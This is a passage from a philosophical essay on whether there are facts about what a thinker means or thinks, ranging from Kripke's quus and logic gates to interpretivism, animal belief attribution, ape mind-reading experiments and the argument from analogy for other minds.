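Kripke considered what else might make it true that you meant plus. A rule you once told yourself, such as counting out two heaps of marbles and then counting them all together, doesn't settle it, because the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way as "plus". Your disposition to answer 125 to 68 + 57 doesn't settle it either. Dispositions are finite, and some numbers are so long that you would die before you had read them. You are also disposed to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry, and if "plus" meant whatever function your answers follow, none of your answers could be wrong. Nor does it help that plus is the simpler function, because simplicity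 can guide a choice between two hypotheses about a fact, and the sceptic denies that there is such a fact.

Kripke's argument goes further than the problem of inferring goals from actions. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knew everything an agent would do, but not what went on inside it. Kripke let his observer look inside the mind as well, and claimed that even God would not find the fact there.

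The same problem arises in a less fanciful form with calculators. According to Robert Cummins's *Interpretational Semantics*, a device adds if getting it to represent two numbers causes it to represent their sum. An eight-digit pocket calculator does this only when the sum fits on its display, and otherwise shows an error. Its behaviour therefore fits a quus-like function better than addition. We say that it adds but runs out of room, because we know its makers intended it to add.

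Kripke suggested, on Wittgenstein's behalf, that we may say someone means plus as long as her answers agree with her community's. Critics replied that a whole community can get a sum wrong, and that its agreement is one more finite pattern of answers.

### From gates to minds

These cases suggest an argument about thought in general:

1. For some thinking systems, all the facts about their inner workings and their behaviour fit two rival accounts of what they are thinking.
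2. Only facts of those kinds could make one account true and the other false.
3. So for those systems, no fact does.

The gate only weakly supports the first step, because people decide what its voltages stand for. *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* (Block 1995), which uses a similar gate with 4-volt and 7-volt states, distinguishes derived from original content. A word on a page has derived content, which it gets from the people who use it, and we could agree to use the same word for something else. Original content is the content a thinker's representations have for the thinker herself, and we can't change that by agreement. If Block is right, our ability to reassign what a gate's voltages stand for is no evidence that we could do the same with a brain's states.

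But this distinction names what the gate lacks without explaining where original content comes from. Most philosophers who resist the argument therefore dispute its second step and look for further facts, usually outside the system.

### What might settle it

**Use and surroundings.** Shagrir's *On Egan's Conception of Computation* imagines a gate that connects pressure sensors to a robot's arm. In one set-up, a high voltage represents pressure, and the gate's output represents pressure on the left side or the right. In the other, a low voltage represents pressure, and the output represents pressure on both sides. Shagrir thinks that what the voltages represent determines whether the gate computes OR or AND. This matches how we would describe the press and the fire alarm. As Fresco and colleagues object, however, it presupposes a theory of representation, and there is no agreed theory. Shagrir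 can take the contents for granted because he wants to know which function the gate computes, but someone who wants to know what a system is thinking can't, because the contents are what they are trying to find out.

Perhaps a part's function, the job it is there to do, determines what it computes. The gate in the press is an AND gate because an engineer put it there to keep the operator's hands out of the way. In animals, natural selection gives parts their jobs. Fresco (2021), in *Long-arm functional individuation of computation*, argues that the relevant job often extends past the sense organs and muscles to things in the world, which may themselves count as the inputs and outputs of a computation.

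The main objection is that a history of selection can also have more than one interpretation. A frog will snap at almost any small dark thing that moves. Its ancestors survived by doing this because most of the small dark things around them were flies, which are food. As Fodor insisted in later work, that history fits a detector for flies, for food, or for small dark moving things. New thoughts look like a further difficulty, since selection never favoured anyone for solving 7 down. Ruth Millikan, who developed one of the main theories of this type, has a good reply based on the chameleon, whose skin has the function of matching whatever the animal sits on, including a background that no chameleon has sat on before. A general ability to represent things could produce new contents in the same way.

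Joe Dewhurst proposed in 2018 that a device's physical make-up fixes its computation, with no appeal to content. On this view, a gate that can be read as either AND or OR has one computational identity, given by its voltages, and the choice between the two readings belongs to a separate, logical level of description. Fresco and Miłkowski reply that this divides devices too finely. If one gate's low range started at 0.1 volts and another's at 0.11, the two would compute different things, and so would almost any two gates in the same telephone. Dewhurst accepted that, taken to its extreme, his view might imply that no two systems are computationally equivalent.

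Fresco and Miłkowski's remedy is to compare only the number of distinct signals, the number of processing units, and the pattern of inputs and outputs. An electrical gate can then be equivalent to a hydraulic one, though they concede that either gate might still serve as an AND or an OR. Physical detail can distinguish one machine from another, but it cannot determine whether a machine's states are about tanks or knights.

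Frances Egan is a realist about the structures that carry out a computation, but not about their everyday content. She thinks that saying a state represents an edge or a fly is a gloss we add to connect the computation with the ability we want to explain. In her *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, she argues that straightforward causal facts explain why the robot's arm moves when it does. Once we have specified what the gate does at each voltage, she sees nothing indeterminate left for content to resolve.

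She seems right about the arm, because we can predict every movement from the wiring without asking what any voltage represents. Shagrir's worry is about her theory, in which the mathematical function a system computes is part of the science and only the everyday content is a gloss. If we cannot distinguish AND from OR scientifically, the mathematical function looks like a gloss too. But if content is always a gloss, then whether someone is thinking about chess or war depends partly on what we want to explain, and this is hard to believe of one's own thoughts.

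### Interpreting the whole person at once

Some philosophers have looked for the answer in how well an interpretation makes sense of everything a person says and does. W. V. Quine began this line of thought in *Word and Object* (1960) with a linguist who meets people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, someone says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also attached rabbit parts and a brief stage in a rabbit's life, so pointing can't show which of these the word means. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same one as before, but only if he has already translated "same". He can also keep any translation of "gavagai" by adjusting his translations of other words.

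Quine concluded that translators could write conflicting manuals that each fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that no fact would make one of them right. Noam Chomsky objected that this is only the ordinary underdetermination of theory by evidence, which physics faces too. Quine answered that two translators might agree on every truth of physics, including every truth about the speakers' brains, and still disagree about what "gavagai" means. This reply works only if facts about meaning must be physical facts or depend wholly on them. Quine believed this, but many of his critics did not.

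Quine also used the principle of charity. If a translation has people asserting something absurd, the translator has probably made a mistake. Donald Davidson gave the principle a much larger role. In one of his examples, your companion watches a ketch sail by and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (Both are two-masted boats, but they differ in where the smaller mast stands.) He may have misjudged the mast's position, or he may use "yawl" for what you call a ketch. What you take him to believe depends on what you take him to mean, much as belief and desire depended on each other in the case of the woman at the two cupboards.

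To get started, Davidson's interpreter assumes that a speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about his surroundings. She finds out which sentences he holds true and when, and works out what they must mean if he is usually right. Davidson did not regard this as a rule of thumb that might turn out to be false. He thought that someone whose beliefs were mostly false, by our lights, would give us no reason to say that he had beliefs about anything. (He also doubted that creatures without language have beliefs at all.)

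Davidson compared interpretations that fit equally well to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which record the same temperature with different numbers. The comparison is persuasive where we know how to convert one interpretation into the other without loss. It is less persuasive for chess and war, because "she is planning a fork with her knight" and "she is planning an attack on two airfields" do not seem to state the same fact.

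Charity can also be excessive. A man who has just arrived from a country where shops close at noon may well believe that the shops here are shut, and an interpreter should not translate his words so that he comes out right. In his paper "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis asked instead what someone with that person's history and evidence ought to believe. He imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, but nothing yet about his mind. The task is to solve for Karl's beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words all together. Charity is one constraint on the solution. Others are that Karl's beliefs and desires should make sense of what he does, and that he should for the most part say what he believes. (Chalmers has since applied the same approach to AI systems.)

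Lewis allowed for some indeterminacy where no solution meets every constraint and different solutions make different compromises. But he refused to accept that two quite different solutions could both be perfect. If someone proved that the known constraints permitted this, he wrote, that would prove only that we had not yet found all the constraints. He later proposed a further constraint, that an interpretation is better if it assigns more natural contents. Some properties are more natural than others because they mark real similarities between things. Adding is more natural than quadding, so Karl means plus. This is a neat answer to Kripke, but a sceptic will ask why Karl's thoughts should favour what is natural, when people easily think about things as artificial as the offside rule.

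### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett applied a similar idea to machines, describing three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. We can follow its voltages (the physical stance) or rely on what its parts and program are meant to do (the design stance). We can also treat it as a rational player, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will make a good move (the intentional stance). He held that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and richly from the intentional stance really has beliefs and desires. He also thought the patterns these predictions rely on are real, and that someone who tracked every particle but ignored them would miss something.

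In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett considered two interpreters who attribute different beliefs to the same person. Their predictions fail in different places but are equally accurate overall. Dennett held that there need be no deeper fact about which interpreter is right. He expected such ties to be extremely rare, and illustrated why with a small crossword he had composed, which has two complete solutions that fit the clues about equally well. Even a four-by-four grid took some ingenuity, and an interpretation of a person's life has to fit far more than a few clues.

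The crossword comparison helps rule out ties between interpretations that arise by luck. It does less to rule out systematic ties, because an interpreter's evidence, unlike a crossword's clues, has no fixed meaning. Quine and Putnam both described reinterpretations that change what every name refers to and change every predicate to match, so that each true sentence stays true. More evidence of the same kind cannot exclude these reinterpretations. Excluding them requires something like Lewis's naturalness or a causal link between words and things.

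Block had raised a different problem in 1981 by imagining a machine that stores a sensible reply to every stretch of conversation possible within an hour and looks each one up. From the intentional stance it would seem an intelligent partner, but few people would say that it thinks about the topic. Dennett answered that no such machine could exist, because the list would be impossibly long. This is true, but it does not show that being predictable from the intentional stance is what makes something a thinker.

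### Realism about content

Quine, Davidson, Lewis and Dennett differ, but philosophers often group them together as interpretivists because they all tie what someone thinks to the best interpretation of her. Fodor was the best-known opponent of this approach. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*, he held that thinking is computation over representations in the brain that are structured much like sentences. He also defended ordinary talk of beliefs and desires. *Staving Off Catastrophe* (Jones, Mulaire and Stich, 1991) quotes his view that its collapse would be "the greatest intellectual catastrophe in the history of our species".

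For a realist like Fodor, one of two equally good interpretations may be false. On his view, the thinker has a particular representation in her head, with particular causal relations to things in the world, whether or not anyone can discover them. A tie between interpretations is therefore underdetermination, whereas for Quine or Dennett it is indeterminacy if it survives every possible piece of evidence.

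In practice, the realist and the interpretivist disagree less than it seems. Fodor held that a symbol needs a connection with the world to mean "knight". If his chess machine has never had any contact with chess sets, armies or people who use it for either, a realist like him can't point to anything that makes it a chess player. Like the interpretivist, he may only be able to make the coarser claim that the machine is running a procedure with a certain structure.

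The woman on the train is a much better case for a definite answer. Clues 7 and 12 are different words in different places on the page, and she had read them at different moments. If someone had asked which one she was working on, she could probably have pointed to it. Realists and interpretivists can both count these as facts that favour one clue. The question might have interrupted her, but there can still be a fact that no test would reveal, as with the starting state of Moore's sealed box.

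A person playing the number game may also differ from the machine, because there may be a fact about whether she is adding numbers or picturing a square. Suppose we could have changed the winning total from 15 to 16 just before she took the 8. If she was adding, she would have carried on with the new total. If she was picturing the square, it would no longer have helped her. Either way, there is a fact about what she was doing, even if the total never changes. But she may have played for so many years that she does neither, and takes the 8 out of habit when her opponent has the 2 and the 5. It would then be true that she was blocking her opponent, but there would be no fact about whether she had a sum or a diagonal in mind.

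## When the thinker's concepts are not ours

The woman on the train could have told us which clue she was working on, and we would have understood her. A dog can't tell us what it is thinking, and even if we could find out exactly, our words might not describe it accurately.

The philosopher Norman Malcolm described a dog chasing the neighbour's cat. The cat runs at full speed towards an oak, but swerves at the last moment and goes up a maple. The dog doesn't see the swerve, so it runs on to the oak, rears up against the trunk and barks into the branches. Anyone watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and Malcolm thought they would almost certainly be right.

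In *Rational Animals* (1982), Davidson asked what exactly observers would be right about if they said a dog thinks a cat went up an oak. Suppose the oak is the oldest tree in sight and also the tree the cat went up the last time the dog chased it. Does the dog think that the cat went up the oldest tree, or up the same tree as last time? Davidson found it hard to make sense of such questions. His radical interpreter began with the sentences a speaker holds true, and a dog holds no sentences true.

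The same questions do make sense about a person. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds*, Sam believes that Benjamin Franklin invented bifocals. He may not believe that the first postmaster general of the United States did, because he may not know that this was Franklin. So replacing the name with the description can turn a true report of Sam's belief into a false one. Philosophers call a report *de dicto* when it aims to capture how the believer thinks of a thing, and not only which thing he is thinking of. We can find out how Sam thinks of Franklin by asking him whether Franklin invented bifocals and whether the first postmaster general did.

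One of Davidson's two alternatives is less hopeless than the other, however. If the cat next ran up the maple in full view and the dog still went to the oak, that would be good evidence that the dog relies on where the cat went before. This part of the problem is ordinary underdetermination, and another chase might solve it. It is much harder to think of a chase that would show whether the dog thinks of the oak as an oak, as a tree, or as one of the tall things that cats disappear into.

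### The web of beliefs

Davidson saw a more basic problem than the choice of description. He argued that to believe anything about a tree, a creature needs many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, and burn. No single one of these beliefs is required, but if a creature has hardly any of them, we have no reason to say that its belief is about a tree. These beliefs depend on others in turn, so a creature that has one belief must have a great many, and most of them must be true.

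Stephen Stich had published a similar argument in 1979, in "Do Animals Have Beliefs?". Starzak and Newen explain in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals* that Davidson required a background of true beliefs, while Stich required a background of beliefs that the believer shares with us. Stich held that if a creature lacks most of our beliefs about trees, we can't use our word "tree" to report what it believes, even if none of its beliefs about trees are false. Davidson's argument therefore implies that the dog has no belief about the cat, while Stich's allows that it may have one that we have no words to report.

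Both arguments might also rule out attributing beliefs to other people, because no two people share all their beliefs. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think this reduces Davidson's principle to absurdity. A Roman farmer knew nothing about cells or photosynthesis, and he may have thought that a nymph lived in his oak. Yet we readily say he believed that his goat was behind it. So the test must be whether a thinker's background beliefs are similar enough to ours, and similarity comes in degrees. Neither Davidson nor Stich says how similar a dog's would have to be.

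Davidson's main argument was different. He held that a creature cannot have beliefs without the concept of belief, and cannot have that concept without a language. He illustrated the first step with surprise. A man believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds nothing. To be surprised, and not just startled, he has to notice that his belief was false, so he must have some idea of the difference between what he believes and how things are. For the second step, Davidson argued that a creature gets this idea only by comparing its view of the world with someone else's, which requires communication.

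The first step of Davidson's argument is hard to accept. It seems possible to be wrong about where a cat went without having any notion of error. A creature that is never surprised in Davidson's sense might still act on false information and later correct it. *Davidson on Believers* argues that on the most plausible consistent readings of the argument, empirical findings can refute one premise or the other. Davidson admitted that a critic could question his reasoning at several points.

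Couto (2022) reads Davidson more charitably, as showing only that we could never confirm that animals think, not that they don't. If we say that a dog believes its owner is home, we can predict that it will wag its tail, but we could also predict a heat-seeking missile's path by saying that it wants to destroy the aeroplane. Young vervet monkeys give the wrong alarm call, older ones respond, and the calls improve. Couto argues that however long we watch, we can't tell whether the young monkey recognised an error or just acquired a better habit.

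Davidson gave this reading some support in a 1975 essay, where he called part of his case "a proposal we need not accept". But in a footnote to *Rational Animals*, he recalls giving the lecture at least ten times under a title announcing that animals can't think. He says he argued then, and argues again in the paper, that creatures without language cannot think, which goes further than doubting that they do. The sceptical position is easier to defend than the one Davidson seems to have held, but it still needs a reason why behaviour other than speech could never be good enough evidence.

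### Naming the object and leaving the rest open

David Armstrong proposed in 1973 that when we say the dog thinks the cat is up the oak, we pick out the things its belief concerns and stay neutral about how it thinks of them. Philosophers call this kind of report *de re*. On Armstrong's analysis, the dog believes something of the form *Rab*, where *a* is whatever concept the dog has that picks out what we call cats, *b* is its concept for what we call trees, and *R* is its concept for the relation we call being up something. Its concepts have to apply to the same things as our words, but they don't otherwise have to resemble our concepts.

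Davidson replied that the dog must still think of the tree under *some* description, and asked what sort of description would suit a dog. This is true, but we can report the dog's thought without knowing that description. Starzak and Newen borrow an example about a boy, Davy, who comes home crying from his first day at school. His mother tells his father that Davy thinks Ms. Sanchez is too strict. Davy doesn't know that his teacher is called Ms. Sanchez, yet the report explains why he is crying.

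The drawback of an object-naming report is that we can predict less from it. Suppose the owner puts up a telegraph pole in the garden and the cat runs behind it. Whether the dog will bark up the pole depends on whether it groups poles with trees, and we can't learn that from Armstrong's report.

Colin Allen, Marc Bekoff and José Luis Bermúdez think we could find out what an animal's concepts are. An experimenter can test which objects a dog treats alike, and then stipulate a meaning for "tree" that includes no more than the dog's behaviour supports. Stich objected to this kind of approach. Suppose tests showed that a dog treats something as a bone only if it has a certain chemical composition. We would know which things the dog's concept applies to, but the dog knows no chemistry, so we would not have said what it thinks about them. This objection seems right, but an experimenter who knows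 what a dog will treat as a bone, and what it will do with it, knows much more than one who can only name the object.

Hans-Johann Glock allows animals only simple thoughts, the kind they could show in what they do without words. A dog can show that it thinks there is a cat in the tree now by pawing at the trunk, but it is hard to see what it could do to show that it thinks the cat will be there next Wednesday, or that all cats climb. Glock's restriction fits common sense well, but it leaves open how we should word even the simple thoughts, since "There is a cat in the tree" still contains the concepts that caused the difficulty.

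### Believing something or other

Starzak and Newen question an assumption behind the whole dispute, that we are justified in saying an animal has beliefs only if we can say which ones. They think we can establish that an animal has beliefs before we can say what they are, by looking at how flexibly it uses information.

Some ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest whenever they detect oleic acid, which corpses give off, so there is no need to suppose that they believe anything about death. The piping plover is a harder case. When a predator walks towards its nest, this small bird pretends to have a broken wing and lures the intruder away. It can learn that a particular person is harmless and stop performing for him. But it uses what it learns only to decide when to start this routine, whereas a belief can combine with many other beliefs and desires. Someone who believes that the sun is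 shining may go to the beach to get a tan, or stay indoors to avoid skin cancer.

Starzak and Newen infer that states can be more or less like beliefs, depending on how many ways an animal can use them. The same animal may have some states that are more like beliefs than others. Vervet monkeys, for example, have a particular escape response for each kind of predator, but use what they know about social relations in many ways.

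Starzak and Newen also defend some specific attributions. Rats in an eight-arm maze can learn that ordinary food in arm 2 in the morning means chocolate in arm 7 at midday. Starzak and Newen attribute that belief to the rats because their representation seems to have separate parts for the kind of food, the place and the time, which the rats can recombine when the experimenter changes the rules. They also think we adjust how we understand such a report to suit the believer. When we say that a three-year-old believes Uncle Bob is coming tomorrow, nobody takes us to mean that she could define "uncle". The report is still useful because it explains why she has started painting him a picture.

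This is a convincing defence of approximate reports. But the adjustment works well for the child partly because we were once three and have talked to many three-year-olds. When we make it for the rat, we learn that "midday" is not quite the right word, but not what would be better.

### Thoughts that no sentence fits

In 2013 the philosopher Jacob Beck asked why we can't find better words for what animals think. *El pensamiento animal y su expresión lingüística* (Danón 2016) introduces the problem with a dog digging for a bone. Using "bone" to describe the dog's thought seems to attribute too much to it, since the dog doesn't know that bones are parts of skeletons. "Food" is too general, because the dog prefers bones to vegetables and noodles, and gnaws them in a way it gnaws nothing else. "Food" may also attribute too much, if the concept includes the idea that animals need it to survive.

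Beck called our failure to find an exact sentence "indeterminacy", but he did not mean that there is no fact to be found. In his view the animal has a perfectly definite thought, and we can't put it into words. He considered four explanations:

- *Too little research.* Scientists may just need more time. Beck replied that they have learned a great deal about animal minds in forty years, and have made no real progress towards exact sentences.
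- *Muteness.* Animals can't tell us what they think. But we can often do without being told. To find out whether someone prefers pears to apples, we can offer both several times and see what she takes. Such experiments are harder to design for animals, but Beck saw no reason why they should be impossible.
- *Unfamiliar contents.* Animals may sort the world into categories that we don't have. Beck compared this with a historian who reads Aristotle on the *psyche*. No modern word matches it, but the historian can learn how the Greeks used theirs.
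- *Non-linguistic format.* Animal thoughts may not be built out of separate parts in the way that sentences are built out of words. This is the explanation Beck favoured.

A difference in format doesn't always matter. Anderson's procedure for rival theories of mental imagery could translate one format into another, provided that the second kept every distinction in the first. Beck claims that sentences can't keep every distinction in many animal thoughts.

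Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever eight times for food, and usually presses between six and ten times. When the task requires sixteen presses, it usually makes between twelve and twenty. The rat seems to represent number with a continuously varying quantity, much as a thermometer represents temperature, and to do so less precisely for larger numbers. "It thinks that eight presses are enough" is too exact. "It thinks that about eight are enough" leaves unspecified how rough the "about" is. We could add a curve that gives the chance of its stopping after each press, but the curve would contain exact numbers, which the rat doesn't have.

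Beck (2019), in *Can we really know what animals are thinking?*, makes the same case for general readers. He begins with Sarah, a research chimpanzee who laboriously learned a rudimentary language. None of the animals that did so mastered the sort of syntax that a three-year-old uses without effort. Beck compares describing her thoughts to describing the *Mona Lisa*. We can say that it shows a woman with a faint smile, which is true but leaves out nearly everything. A list of the colour at every point would leave out much less, but he denies that such a long description is a translation. Someone could memorise the list and not know that the picture was of a woman. Beck claims only that animals don't think in sentences like ours, not that they think in pictures.

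The same difficulty arises within a single person. Humans and other animals seem to share some basic systems for tracking objects, space and rough quantities. Starzak and Newen quote Beck's remark that when we try to put the representations in these systems into words, "we distort their contents". If he is right, someone who glimpsed a flock of birds could not tell us exactly how many there seemed to be, however long she tried.

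Danón accepts that format explains some of the difficulty, but not all. She argues that an animal's content could differ from ours in two ways. The category a dog applies to bones may include things we don't call bones, or it may cover the same things but pick them out by different features, as something to gnaw rather than as part of a skeleton. So even a dog that thought in sentences might have no word that meant "bone".

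Beck's comparison with the historian is too optimistic here, because the historian can read many pages of Greek by people whose lives were much like ours, and we have no texts by dogs. Danón's combined explanation also helps us decide what to do when we fail to put a particular thought into words. If the dog has an unfamiliar category, we can coin a word for it and refine the word as we run more tests. If the problem is the format of the dog's thought, new words will bring us closer but never be exact.

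### Flies, food and small dark things

The dog's oak was one object with several descriptions, but with a frog that snaps at small dark moving things, it is unclear which object or property its state represents. The frog snaps at a pellet that an experimenter throws past it just as it does at a fly, and it may sit among dead flies without eating because they don't move. We can take the state that sets off the snap to mean any of three things, and our choice affects when we count the frog as mistaken.

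| If the state means | Snapping at a fly | Snapping at an edible beetle | Snapping at a pellet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | Correct | Mistake | Mistake |
| Food | Correct | Correct | Mistake |
| Small dark moving thing | Correct | Correct | Correct |

The frog behaves the same way in all three rows, so we can't choose between them by watching it snap. Its evolutionary history may not be enough either, as Fodor argued. Philosophers who think that a state's biological function fixes its content disagree about this case. Millikan bases the content on what the rest of the frog needs from the state, which is food, while Karen Neander bases it on what the visual system can respond to, which is something small, dark and moving.

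This is an instance of the problem of distal content. A state in an animal's head has a chain of causes, and we have to say which link it represents. The proximal links are the evidence that reaches the animal, and the distal link is the thing in the world. Buckner, in *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading*, shows that the problem arises for human concepts too. We recognise cows by how they look, moo and smell, so someone could fool us by disguising a horse as a cow, playing a recorded moo and adding some manure. Our concept of a cow therefore matches those looks, sounds and smells more reliably than it matches cows, yet we still think about cows. A theory that makes content depend only on the most reliable match would imply that we think only about appearances.

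### Seeing, or only looking

Psychologists have met the same problem in experiments on whether apes understand what others see. In the best-known design, a subordinate chimpanzee and a dominant one compete for two pieces of food, one in the open and one behind a barrier that hides it from the dominant. The subordinate tends to go for the hidden piece. It may know what its rival can see, or it may only have learned to avoid food that lies in an unobstructed line from a dominant's eyes.

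Researchers call this the logical problem. Robert Lurz, a philosopher, gave a general recipe for it. Take any explanation on which one animal attributes a mental state to another, and list the observable cues it would have to rely on. Then remove the mental state and suppose that the animal reacts to the cues alone. Since it must notice the cues on either account, both predict the same behaviour. (Some sceptics prefer the second account as simpler, in the spirit of Morgan's canon, but simplicity has several meanings here and they don't all point the same way.)

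Lurz designed an experiment to test whether a chimpanzee tracks only its rival's line of gaze or also works out how things look to the rival. A subordinate chimpanzee first learns that its rival takes yellow bananas, which are real, when it can see and reach them, and leaves orange ones, which are fake. The subordinate then learns, alone and with toys, that yellow objects look orange behind a transparent red screen and that a clear screen doesn't change how they look. In the test, a yellow banana is behind a red screen and an orange one is behind a clear screen, and the rival has a line of gaze to both. A subordinate that tracks only lines of gaze should leave the yellow banana alone, while one that works out that the banana will look orange to the rival should take it.

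Buckner applied Lurz's recipe to Lurz's own design. The subordinate may have learned that an inexperienced animal acts the same way towards a yellow thing behind a red screen as towards an orange thing in the open. It has seen its rival leave orange bananas in the open, so it expects the rival to leave a yellow banana behind the screen too, and it need not think about how anything looks. Better controls could stop the subordinate from learning this from its own behaviour, but they could not separate how an object looks from what it seems to offer, because the subordinate discovers both at once.

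He concluded that this is the problem of distal content again, rather than a problem of experimental logic, with seeing in place of the cow and the line of gaze in place of the moo. His solution adapts the philosopher Fred Dretske's 1986 idea of looking at how an animal's evidence changes as it learns. Suppose an animal notices its errors and keeps adding new cues, all of which help it track seeing. Then its state represents seeing, even if at any given moment it responds only to cues and is sometimes wrong. On this test, whether a frog can learn to ignore pellets matters more than how often it snaps at them.

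The animal's needs also matter when we decide what it represents. A subordinate wants to avoid a beating, which it risks if the dominant *sees* it take the food. The direction of the dominant's eyes matters to the subordinate only as a sign of what the dominant sees. Buckner doesn't think this argument justifies every generous attribution. Chimpanzees choose stones of suitable weight for cracking nuts, but they may represent only the effort of lifting them. A chimpanzee has its own reason to avoid effort, so we don't have to assume that it represents weight.

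Buckner noted that nobody had yet carried out most of the experiments sceptics had asked for. Researchers have since tried several designs in which an animal has to rely on its own past experience or respond to a rival it can't see. In 2015 Katja Karg and colleagues gave chimpanzees experience with two kinds of cover, one opaque and one see-through, which looked equally opaque from where the chimpanzees later stood. The chimpanzees took account of which cover a person could see through when they were competing with that person for food, but not when they only had the chance to follow the person's gaze.

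Buckner, Thomas Bugnyar and Stephan Reber studied ravens, which hide food and steal from one another. The ravens first learned to look through a peephole into the next room. Later they hid food while a loudspeaker in that room played the sounds of another raven. They guarded their food as if a rival were watching, but only when the peephole was open. No other raven was there, so they could not have been following another bird's gaze.

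In 2019 Fumihiro Kano and colleagues gave one group of apes experience with an opaque barrier and another group experience with a barrier that looked the same from a distance but was see-through up close. Both groups then watched a film in which someone moved an object while an actor was behind the barrier. The apes that had experienced the opaque barrier tended to look in advance towards the place where the actor had last seen the object, but the other group did not. Because both groups watched the same film, no rule about its visible cues can explain the difference.

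These results are hard to explain if animals follow a few fixed rules about eyes and barriers, but they don't quite defeat the recipe. An ape may have learned that one kind of barrier interrupts a line of gaze and another does not, an objection Lurz had raised to earlier proposals of the same type. But apes can work out a line of gaze from their own experience, and ravens can apply the idea to a bird they only hear, which makes it very similar to the idea of seeing. To distinguish the two, an experimenter would need a case where there is a line of gaze but no seeing, such as a dominant chimpanzee that is blind but still turns its open eyes towards the food. Buckner suggests testing whether subordinates can learn that such a gaze is harmless. If a subordinate learned this, and also took food in front of the blind animal in places where the two had never met, a rule about lines of gaze would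 be a poor description of what it had learned.

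## Arguing from one's own mind to another's

Experimenters can control what an ape has learned about a barrier. A passenger who wonders about the woman opposite usually has only her behaviour and his own mind to go on. The traditional account of how he could reason from one to the other is the argument from analogy:

1. In me, mental state M goes with behaviour B in circumstances C.
2. She shows behaviour B in circumstances C.
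3. She is like me in the relevant respects.
4. So she is probably in state M.

John Stuart Mill gave the best-known version of this argument in 1865, and *Meeting Other Minds* (Vaaja, 2014) quotes it at length. Mill found a regular sequence in himself: something happened to his body, he had a feeling, and he behaved in a certain way. In other people he could observe the bodily change and the behavior but not the feeling. Since in his own case the bodily change never led to the behavior without a feeling in between, he concluded that other people had feelings too. He compared this with how Newton showed that the force that makes an apple fall would also keep the planets in their orbits, which nobody asked Newton to support by proving that no other force could do it.

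In *My Philosophical Development*, Bertrand Russell (1959) turned the argument into a general postulate. It applies to two kinds of event, A and B, where we have reason to believe that A causes B whenever we can observe both. If we then observe B but can't observe A, A probably occurred. For example, A might be a feeling of thirst and B the words "I'm thirsty".

Mill and Russell wanted to show that other people have minds at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* (2005) reports general agreement that this is the philosophical problem, and that being sure what is happening in someone's mind on a particular occasion is a separate question. Dowling's *Arguments for Other Minds* (1988) also separates the two questions. The encyclopedia's newer entry, also titled *Other Minds*, adds that philosophers used to give little or no thought to whether answering the first would help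 with the second.

### From "she is thinking" to "she is thinking this"

Suppose the passenger does crosswords himself. In the generic conclusion, M is just "thinking". The first premise is then nearly true, because he is almost always thinking about something when he holds a pen over an unfinished grid and moves his lips. He can see that the second premise is true. The third requires only that she is awake and has a brain like his.

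If M is something specific, such as "working on 7 down", the first premise fails. His own pen has hovered while he worked on hundreds of different clues, tried to remember whether he had locked the car, or thought about lunch, so the premise doesn't single out any one thought for him to attribute to her. At most he can estimate frequencies. If his mind was on the crossword in nine out of ten such pauses, he has some reason to think that hers is too. This gives him a prior for the kind of thinking she is doing, but he still can't tell which of her fourteen blank clues she is on.

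Working on 7 down causes people to hold a pen over a grid, so by Russell's postulate, the passenger who sees her pen hovering should conclude that she is probably working on 7 down. By the same reasoning, she is probably working on 12 across and on each of the other blank clues, although she is working on only one at a time. In the 1948 argument that Dowling quotes, Russell includes the missing condition that *only* A can cause B, which he believed from observing himself. Having a mind is plausibly the only possible cause of an hour of sensible conversation, but one particular thought is not the only possible cause of a silence.

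The argument can still support a specific conclusion when the behaviour is distinctive enough. If a man at his front door pats all his pockets and then empties his bag onto the step, he is almost certainly thinking that he can't find his key. When I do that at my own front door, I am hardly ever thinking anything else.

The other two premises also become harder to satisfy when we want to know exactly what a silent person is thinking. Silences are much alike, so the passenger can easily match her behaviour to his own past behaviour, but the match is weak evidence of what she is thinking. The relevant circumstances now include what she read at breakfast and whom she is going to meet. The two people must also be alike. Stemmer's *The Hypothesis of Other Minds* reports the philosopher Robert Pargetter's requirement that the two cases have enough relevant similarities and no relevant differences.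 A human body and human behaviour may be enough similarity for inferring that she has a mind. But whether she is thinking about irises depends on whether she has noticed that a pupil can be part of an eye. The passenger would have to know some of what is on her mind before he could use the argument to find out the rest.

### Generalising from a single case

The most common objection is that the argument from analogy generalises from one case. Philosophy Talk's *The Problem of Other Minds* compares it to seeing a box of Kleenex on the front seat of one of two hundred cars on a freeway and concluding that all the others have one. Sober (2000), in *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, says that he should not conclude from owning a purple bow tie that you own one.

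A. J. Ayer replied that each of us has observed many links between mental states and behaviour, not just one. But each of us has observed these links in only one person. Sober compares this to drawing thousands of times from one urn to learn what is in another. Alec Hyslop and Frank Jackson found a further problem. Some of my own behaviour, such as a knee jerk, happens without any mental state, so my observations show only that *many* instances of human behaviour come with mental states. That could be true even if half the people around me had no minds.

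Hyslop and Jackson defended the argument by saying that one case is enough if it can establish a causal link. Hyslop later argued that the link has to run from brain states to mental states. Like causes have like effects, so if a certain state of my brain produces a feeling in me, a similar state should produce a similar feeling in her. We can't reason the other way, from similar behaviour to a similar mental cause, because another person's behaviour might have a purely physical cause. Hyslop's argument supports the generic conclusion fairly well, since human brains have the same general plan. For the specific conclusion, the passenger would have to know that her brain was in the same state as his had been on some earlier occasion, which he can't see from his seat.

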